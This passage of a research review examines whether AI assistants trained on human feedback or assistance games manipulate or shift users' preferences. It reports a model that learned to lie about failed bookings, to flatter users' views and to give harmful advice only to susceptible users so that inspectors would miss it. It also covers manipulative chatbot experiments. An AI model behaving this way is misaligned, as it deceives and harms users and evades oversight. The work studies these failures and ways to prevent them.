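| Horizon | Leave her alone | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
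| 16 | 16 | 15 |

An AI with a horizon of 5 or 16 would not influence her, but one with a horizon of 10 would. A designer who lengthened the horizon from 5 to 10 to stop clickbait would introduce this other kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but no even one, though such a case is unlikely to arise in practice.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses each video by predicting how long the user will go on watching in that session. Its predictions come from sessions in which it also chose the later videos. If its developers keep retraining it on its own results, this process works like a standard algorithm for long-term planning and, with accurate enough predictions, reaches the same policy as that algorithm, even though the recommender compares only the immediate options.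 Real recommenders have imperfect predictions and changing users, so how close they come to that policy is an open question.

### Could θ be part of the state?

An ordinary MDP can describe a world that changes in response to the AI, so a natural suggestion is to treat Bob's mind as part of that world by adding $\theta$ to the state and writing a single reward function $R(s_t,\theta_t,a_t,s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})$.

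The AI can then predict how Bob will change, but someone still has to choose the reward values. When the AI first shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, he evaluates that step at −100, while the man he is about to become evaluates it at +100. The single function has to return one number for both. If it uses the $\theta$ of the present moment, it is the same as real-time reward, and the AI makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, even though this choice may look neutral.

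Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule for scoring complete histories, an MDP whose state includes the history has exactly the same optimal policies, so an MDP can represent any choice of which preferences count. Armstrong's compound rewards are just as flexible. A robot with a prior over such rewards would still have an uninfluenceable learning process, but whether converting Bob gave a reward of 100 or −100 would depend on that prior.

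Carroll and colleagues doubt that Bob has a "true" reward function for the AI to find, one that already weighs his different selves correctly, and they don't think anyone could find it if he did. Inferring it from what he says and does would require a correct model of all his biases, and behaviour alone isn't enough to build one. Asking him directly would work only if he could first become fully informed and impartial, which nobody can do.

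Pettigrew has proposed that a person facing a life-changing decision should maximise a weighted average of what her different selves want. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but point out that someone has to choose the weights. If the person chooses them afresh at each decision, her plans may become inconsistent. Natural Bob would presumably give conspiracy theorist Bob's preferences a weight near zero, and after his conversion he would do the same to natural Bob's.

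### The same numbers with a different story

Diana's case uses the same numbers as Bob's. When she is tired, she values inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100, and once she has energy she values them at −100 and 100. The nudge gives her energy for the next step, just as conspiracy theories convert Bob.

Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would be glad if it got Diana off the couch. No rule based only on rewards and transitions can do both, because these are the same in the two cases. An AI that maximizes real-time reward would influence both people, while one that maximizes initial reward would influence neither. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer in each case, the formal structure of a DR-MDP may not contain enough information to identify it.

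This argument depends on wanting different answers, and someone who thinks that tired people have a right to be left alone can reject it. One can also object that the model leaves out deception, since conspiracy theories presumably mislead Bob, whereas exercise doesn't deceive Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they think designers would find it very hard to write down everything relevant and get people to evaluate it. They also note that the formalism makes this harder, because each $R_\theta$ evaluates actions and states of the world but not the change from one $\theta$ to another. A person therefore has no direct way to say that she is happy to change her mind after an honest argument but not after a trick.

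### Is the conspiracy example fair?

A supporter of real-time reward could say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is such a disaster for Bob, he should rate it much lower than −100. Over 30 steps, a first evaluation below −2,600 would be enough to protect him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting. Natural Bob would be choosing his number to tip the sum in his favor, and conspiracy theorist Bob could then raise his own number to tip it back, without the two ever settling.

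Carroll and colleagues also give a simpler case in which the two selves agree, but maximizing real-time reward goes against what both want. A person evaluates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, she evaluates everything 20 points higher, with inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns $0+20+25=45$. The higher total is better for her only if a point means the same thing to both selves, so that she really is better off after the change. Someone who believes that might accept influencing her, but Carroll and colleagues would rather respect what both selves want.

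Another weakness of the example is that Bob's change may be mostly a change of belief. Because $\theta$ covers the whole cognitive state, the model treats being misinformed, being hungry and coming to love poetry as the same kind of event. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change in someone's reward function, and they suggest that a designer could score everything by what the person would think if her beliefs were correct. That might well settle Bob's case, but it wouldn't settle Derek's, because he already accepts that poetry may not make him happy and wants it anyway. Derek's case is therefore the better test of whether changing preferences are themselves a problem.

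More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argued in *Constructive Alignment* that most work on changing preferences still asks which values should count, when it should ask how people form values while using AI systems. This criticism applies to most of the eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation they use. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern the whole course of a person's preferences, for example by checking that she endorses the changes on reflection and that they don't result from manipulation.

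They also describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. On this view, Diana may want to stay on the couch while also being committed to getting fit, so tired Diana and energetic Diana need not be rival selves. A single $\theta$ per moment doesn't show this conflict. However, an assistant that can see both layers still has to decide whether to nudge her.

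Their review of the psychology raises a further difficulty for relying on initial preferences. People often form their preferences only when asked, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the probabilities were identical. If asking the question helps to create the preference, the assistant influences $\theta_0$ in the process of learning it.

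Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive rule for what is optimal when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one. A good friend of Derek's might encourage him to write for a few months and then ask how it was going. None of the eight objectives requires an assistant to do that, though some would allow it.

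## Do people and trained systems behave as the critics fear?

Bob and Derek are fictional, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers that describe them. How much such cases matter in practice depends on whether AI systems can change what real people want and whether training would lead them to try. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from chatbots that have never played an assistance game. The largest test of an assistance game took place in Minecraft.

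### Do conversations with AI change what people want?

It is easier to change what someone chooses than what she wants. If a chatbot persuades a shopper that a fitness tracker has no subscription fee, she may buy it while still wanting the same things as before. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, mostly measured changes of this kind. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a tracker on a budget or responding to criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One agent tried to help, another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

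In the shopping problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The rate with the neutral agent was far lower, though Sabour and colleagues report it as 28.3% in their results and 35.8% in their abstract. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3% and 41.5% with the manipulative agents and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made almost no difference. More than three quarters of participants found the manipulative agents helpful.

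These effects are large, but each participant was acting for an imaginary person whose needs the experimenters had written in advance. Those needs stayed the same, and only the participant's judgement of what would meet them changed. In the delivery example, this would be like getting someone to say "A" when she still needs package B. The experimenters also supplied the hidden aims and didn't check whether the effects lasted.

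Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to measuring what people care about. They asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other acts with a control chatbot that kept the conversation neutral.

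| Ratings | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratings, chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Low ratings, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control conversations | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control ratings averaged close to the middle, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing at random which way the chatbot pushed would have been a cleaner test. The sample was also small, with 26 people in the strictness comparison, and opinions about how severely to punish the acts did not shift consistently.

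Larger trials have studied whom people prefer to talk to about their own personal problems. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and separately whether they would choose a human.

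| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Since the non-personal group hardly changed, daily use alone doesn't explain the shift. The groups started from different levels, but the differences in the final answers remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for this, except that the fall in choosing a human was not significant in the open group. A more serious limitation is that most of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or missed too many tasks, so the results describe people willing to keep talking to a chatbot every day. The researchers also relied on survey answers and didn't track whom the participants actually turned to.

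In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The paper's counts show that 67.7% of those assigned to an AI and 62.2% of those assigned to a stranger had initially chosen an AI. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% and 45.5% respectively said they would choose an AI next time. Most of the gap between the groups therefore comes from people who came to prefer talking to a stranger.

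Participants' beliefs changed as well. Those who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgemental than expected. Many may have wanted a sympathetic listener throughout and learned where to find one. A fixed $\theta$ could describe such a person, just as it describes someone still discovering which café she prefers.

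Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether a chatbot's manner matters. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or were in a control group without one. Some chatbots were sycophantic, meaning they actively affirmed the user's views, while others were neutral or challenging. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was also lower, at 5.51 against 5.70, although people spent as much time with others as before. Both effects were small, and the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted.

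The best evidence of a change in what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions that sought a personal relationship with the user to different degrees. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how keen they had been at the start. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no significant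 difference a month later.

This is harder to explain as people discovering something they had always wanted, because they enjoyed the chatbot less over time. About 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 exposed to it. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. An assistant trying to infer $\theta$ from these people would have to decide whether their wanting or their liking was the better guide.

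Wanting a chatbot's company is a smaller change than adopting new values. These longer trials mostly concern everyday wants and goals, and only the small study of moral ratings concerns a deeper layer of preference, as Kanwal and Tran distinguish them. No one had trained the chatbots to plan changes in their users. The trials show that some preferences change, but not how much a capable system could change them if it had an incentive to.

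### What does training on approval teach a model?

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained a chatbot on the kind of reward that assistance games are meant to avoid. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the process began again. There were four settings:

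| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it, which put the user in a better mood for later ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
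| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

Only some of this influences what people do or want. In the therapy setting, the user already wanted the drugs, so the chatbot learned to tell him what he hoped to hear. The third setting is closest to the critics' worry, because changing the user's decision also changed his later ratings in the chatbot's favor. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

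In a more troubling version of the therapy setting, nearly all the simulated users disapproved of harmful encouragement, and only 2% rewarded it. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to those 2% and sensible advice to the rest. The users' descriptions initially hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints as long as something else distinguished the two groups. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing the susceptible users.

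Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. The first mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which had barely detected the problem. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage the trip, which is harder to catch. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

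The simulated users approved of what they were instructed to approve of, so the study can't show how common such users are in real life. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough. They also had little success with longer conversations, where training became unstable, so the results are better evidence about quick ways of winning approval than about slow changes to someone's preferences.

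Later research with real users suggests that approval does reward some of the same behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms.

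Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that predicts which replies people will prefer and can supply the reward during training. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it did not reliably discourage riskier replies and sometimes favoured them. Among the rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, but a change in which users leave ratings could explain the increase.

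In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. Many said it understood them best. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings from a single session overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

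The evidence establishes that the signal is flawed in the way critics of approval training say. It does not prove that approval training caused the trend, or that a leading model of late 2026 would respond to such training as Llama did. Developers now also use written principles and artificial examples, though human ratings still play a part.

These failures don't refute CIRL, because a model trained on approval isn't playing an assistance game. It resembles the delivery robot that is scored by what the person says. However, if an assistance-game player's model of the human treated every thumbs-up as a sincere and well-informed judgement, the player could conclude that drugs were good for the user in the therapy chat and give him the same advice.

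### What has a trained assistance-game player done?

Laidlaw and colleagues' building game is a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees the house she has to build as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and her actions. Both can move around, place blocks and break them. A correct placement or removal adds 1 to their shared reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1. If the assistant gives a block probability $p$ of being right, placing it adds $2p-1$ on average, so guessing helps only when $p$ is above one half.

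PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Even its best version built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues devised AssistanceZero, which separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates the blueprint and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses these estimates to look several moves ahead. With the same simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

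The assistant needed a simulated human to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared them with several models of human behaviour. Two models that chose actions to maximise reward, one of them an approximation of noisy rationality, completed at least 96% of the house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. The model they chose imitated the recordings but used search to favour moves that scored well, and it completed 44%. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models were the worst at helping other simulated humans. In this game at least, the usual assumption of noisy rationality was a poor basis for learning to help.

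The next comparison was with other ways of training an assistant. One alternative learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next piece of code. Another started from that predictor and then learned to copy recordings of an expert human assistant, a method called supervised fine-tuning. All the assistants worked with the same simulated human.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke |
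|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Next-action predictor | 2.3% | 240 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human approval, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The assistance game produced by far the best helper in the experiment, but without that comparison the results can't show that it avoids the behavior Llama learned from its simulated users.

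In a trial, 16 people each built the same house alone, with each of two AI assistants and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

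This is encouraging evidence that a trained assistance-game player can treat a person's objection as information, but it barely tests manipulation. The blueprint is fixed before the first move, and the assistant can't change it. The two players can't talk, so the assistant can't flatter or mislead the person in words. The assistant also learned by playing with a simulation, so it got no reward for tricks that work only on real people.

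The assistant could still get in the person's way, and a reason to do so can easily arise. In one failed attempt to make learning easier for PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Under the shared reward, a correct block is worth 1 whoever places it, so the assistant gains nothing by stopping the person.

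Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task drawn from a large collection, and a second would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would have access to the task, so an assistant that merely fooled the user would get a low score. The task would be as fixed as the blueprint, but the reward would be the judge's opinion, and Williams and colleagues expect that assistants could game AI judges too. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest scoring the assistant by tests that the user can't see, which would reward it for fixing bugs the user hasn't noticed.

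## Can an assistance game allow for preferences that change?

In the Minecraft game, the person wants the same house from the first block to the last. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to give her a new $\theta$ every round, so that she might want coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, takes this approach. In its model, $\theta$ can change any number of times, but the players' actions cannot affect what it changes to.

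### A new θ every day

The game lasts $T$ rounds. Before the first round, "nature" (the theorists' name for whatever the players don't control) sets the whole list $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(T)}$. In each round, the human sees that round's $\theta$ and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. No state carries over between rounds, so only learning connects them. Unlike the robot in the 2016 model, this assistant also sees the reward after each round.

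Suppose that over 100 days someone wants tea on 50, coffee on 30 and juice on 20, and that she can signal only by putting out a mug or a glass. The best fixed code for those days is a mug for tea and a glass for coffee, or the reverse, and it gets 80 days right. If she and the assistant get 70 right while they work out a code, their assistance regret is 10. In general,

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_t r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_t r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

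where the first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same list, and the second is what the players did earn. Exact regret has $\alpha=1$. The paper's guarantee uses $\alpha = 1-1/e$, or about 0.63, so in the example the players only have to match 63% of 80, which is about 51 days.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players and prove that the total shortfall from this lower target grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan, the bound improves to $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes roughly four times as many rounds.

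The factor of 0.63 comes from a covering problem. The assistant can attach one response to each signal, each response suits some of her possible wants, and the players need a set of responses that covers as many days as possible. Because each extra response tends to add less than the one before, the players can achieve 63% of the best result. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised solutions exist for a large family of problems that most researchers believe have none.

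The theorem requires much more of the human than of the assistant. She has to review her past wants, calculate which pair of codes would have served them well, and change her own code rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. The assistant only runs a separate learning routine for each signal. The theorem shows that two such players can learn to cooperate, but it doesn't establish whether real people behave anything like its human player.

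The model covers moods that follow the weather or the calendar, but it excludes any taste the person picks up from the assistant. The shift in moral ratings that Teng and colleagues produced with a short chatbot conversation would violate this central restriction. The restriction also matters for safety. The players' total reward values each day according to that day's $\theta$, which is the same real-time reward that made it worthwhile to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. That reward is harmless here because the assistant can't change the list of $\theta$ values.

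### When preferences respond to the game

In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues remove the restriction and let nature choose each preference after seeing everything the players have done. Exact regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever learning algorithm the players use. If the human has $M$ possible actions, where $M$ is at least two and smaller than the number of possible preferences, there are games in which the players lose at least

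$$\frac{M-1}{2M+2}$$

per round on average. This is one sixth for two actions and one quarter for three, and it approaches one half as $M$ grows.

The example of the mug and the glass shows why. Let the reward be 1 for the right drink and 0 otherwise. Over any period, she wanted her least frequent choice on at most a third of the days, so a code that ignored that drink would have been right on at least two thirds of them.

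During play, the two of them can randomize independently, but nature knows the probabilities. Suppose the assistant would bring tea more than half the time when she wants tea, and coffee more than half the time when she wants coffee. Then it must answer one signal, the mug or the glass, with tea more than half the time and the other with coffee more than half the time. Whichever she puts out for juice, the assistant brings juice less than half the time, so nature makes her want juice. If she would get tea or coffee no more than half the time when she wants it, nature picks that drink instead. The players therefore average at most one half, while the best code in hindsight averages at least two thirds, so the difference is at least one sixth.

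This bound applies to exact regret. With two signals, it doesn't contradict the weaker guarantee. The weaker target is then only 63% of two thirds, or 0.42, and the players might still average 0.5. With four signals and five drinks, the weaker target rises to $0.632\times0.8\approx0.506$, but nature can hold the players to 0.5. So the weaker guarantee also fails once there are enough signals, if only by a little at first.

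This result assumes that nature is an adversary that makes the person want whatever the assistant is least ready to provide, so it doesn't prove that no assistant can help people whose preferences it influences. An assistant that shaped her preferences would make her want what it is most ready to provide. If it could make her want tea every day, it would bring tea every day and have zero regret, because regret is measured against the best code for the preferences she ended up with. Low assistance regret is therefore no evidence that the assistant left her preferences alone. To get an assistant that does, the designer has to say something about the assistant's own part in changing them.

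### Penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and two colleagues, 2022) suggests that designers forecast how a recommender would change its users' preferences before they deploy it, and then train it to avoid suspicious changes. Three of the four researchers also co-wrote the 2016 CIRL paper. In their method, a neural network trained on records of what users saw and chose estimates each user's current preferences. The designer can then simulate how those preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

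The designer then needs a standard for which movements are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They name two "safe" paths, preferences that stay where they started and preferences as they would have developed with random recommendations, and treat departures from these with suspicion. The recommender maximises a sum of three scores for the items the user chooses:

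$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t x_t\cdot\big(u_t + \nu_1 u_0 + \nu_2 u^{\text{rnd}}_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, and multiplying it by a set of preferences gives the item's value under those preferences. The first score uses her current preferences, $u_t$, the second uses her initial preferences, $u_0$, and the third uses the preferences she would have had with random recommendations, $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1 in the experiments.

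The test used simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users behaved more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table shows the average total over an interaction. Both training and scoring used the simulated users' true preferences. "Short-sighted" systems optimized only for the next choice, and "far-sighted" ones used reinforcement learning over the whole interaction.

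| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Short-sighted, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system got the most engagement by steering users into one region, where they consumed things that their earlier selves valued at about zero. The penalty reduced that engagement by 30%. As expected, the penalised system has the highest sum, since it was trained to maximise that sum. More usefully, a system trained only on the network's simulated users did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. The network was less reliable for evaluating systems. Its estimate for an unpenalised system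 was 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, although it still ranked the systems correctly.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The method also needs a model of how users choose given their preferences, so it has the same human-model problem as ordinary assistance games.

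The designer picks the baseline, and random recommendations are an odd stand-in for how preferences would change naturally. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to use the preference changes of a user who could see and digest all existing content, but nobody can collect data from such a user, so they used random recommendations instead. In the simulation, the random recommender also shifted people's preferences, towards the region opposite the one favoured by the unpenalised systems.

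This scoring also penalizes changes that people welcome. Suppose a listener has come to love jazz through her recommender. She now values a jazz track at 3, but she would have valued it at −1 at the start, or if she had only ever seen random suggestions. The track scores $3-1-1=1$. A pop song worth 1 to all three versions of her scores 3, so the recommender steers her back to pop. Carroll and colleagues later found the same drawback in natural shifts reward, because a system that uses it doesn't try to help anyone improve on the path they were already on.

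### Removing the motive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the change itself alone and take away the profit. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Someone's political beliefs are an example. The agent chooses its action $a$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

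which is its total reward $\mathcal{U}$, given its later policy $\pi$, calculated as if the delicate state $Z$ had developed the way it would have after some default action $\bar a$. In the causal diagrams used earlier, this deletes the arrows that lead from the agent's action to the person's preferences. Whatever the agent gains by other routes still counts.

In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent shoves him into the river to get past. The path-specific agent calculates the value of shoving him as if he would still be on the path afterwards, so shoving him gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it bases each new decision on where he is at that point.

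This flexibility sets the method apart from both the penalty and the initial-reward rule. If the jazz lover's taste has changed, for whatever reason, the agent takes the new taste as its starting point and plays jazz. It has no reason to stop her from learning, but it also gets no credit for teaching her. The method therefore suits a music service better than a music teacher, whose job is partly to change what pupils enjoy.

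A system with no incentive to change its users' preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. They tried three defaults: freezing preferences at their starting values, letting them develop under random recommendations, and assuming that each user would come to like her favourite topic slightly more. All three reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, because a service that accurately predicts what people like shows them more of it. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

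The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also note that the content that most interests someone, given her present views, may happen to be content that would radicalise her, and an agent that is not trying to influence her politics would still serve it.

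To calculate an article's score, the designer has to know what a reader would click on next month if she had seen the article today but her tastes had developed as though she hadn't. No experiment can produce such a reader, and Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step the quantity can't be measured from experiments without further assumptions. A simulation can compute it, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation's model of how tastes form. The designer also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The counterfactual remedy for rigged learning is a special case of their method, which explains why it left the designer with the same sort of choice.

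### A budget for influence

An agent can be free of bad motives and still change someone a great deal, so Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount. Their Constructive Alignment framework puts several constraints on the assistant, and the one they call bounded influence compares its policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$. At each time $t$, they measure the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have under each policy:

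$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

$B$ is the total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ the most allowed at any one time.

The formulas have some odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but it restricts the gap from the baseline, so someone could never end up far from the baseline, however slowly she moved. A small lasting change can also use more of the budget than a large brief one. Suppose a reading app permanently raises a child's interest in books by one point, and the budget is 30. The gap adds one point at every step, so the budget is gone after 30 steps, even if the app did nothing after the first. A ten-point change that wears off after two steps uses only 20. Because the distance is between expected preferences, the measured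 influence could be zero for a system that was equally likely to push a moderate to either political extreme.

Better formulas could fix these problems, for example by penalizing only new change and by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Kanwal and Tran present their formula as a sketch and leave the distance, the limits and the baseline open. They have not tested it on people or in simulation.

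Their treatment of the baseline is more flexible than the earlier ones. The baseline could be minimal intervention for many products, but they suggest a human tutor for educational software. A pupil who comes to love algebra as quickly with the software as she would have with a tutor then uses none of the budget, so welcome change is allowed if someone has recognised in advance that it is welcome in that setting. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction, because leaving that path would count as influence.

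Another constraint in Constructive Alignment helps distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise, which had identical numbers in the discussion of the eight objectives. The paper tracks beliefs separately from preferences and requires that an assistant not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. This rules out converting Bob to conspiracy theories but permits nudging Diana to exercise. It doesn't help with Derek's case, because he has his facts right. A further constraint tests whether the person, judging by her final preferences, endorses the whole course of events, but Bob would endorse it once he believed the conspiracy theories. Someone therefore still has to choose limits tight enough to prevent changes that people welcome only afterwards.

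### Norms for the role

Each of these methods still aims to satisfy a person's preferences, either those they have at some time or those they would have on some imagined path. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that an assistant should instead follow the standards appropriate to its role, much as we expect a good teacher or doctor to do, and should treat preferences as information it needs for the job.

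One modest repair is for the assistant to serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works when she is discovering her tastes, like the café-goer in the bandit game, or when she has been misled. But some changes don't make a person better informed. Her preferences may drift, or she may deliberately take up a new way of life or get used to oppressive conditions. In these cases, neither her old nor her new preferences correct the other, and more information won't settle which the assistant should serve.

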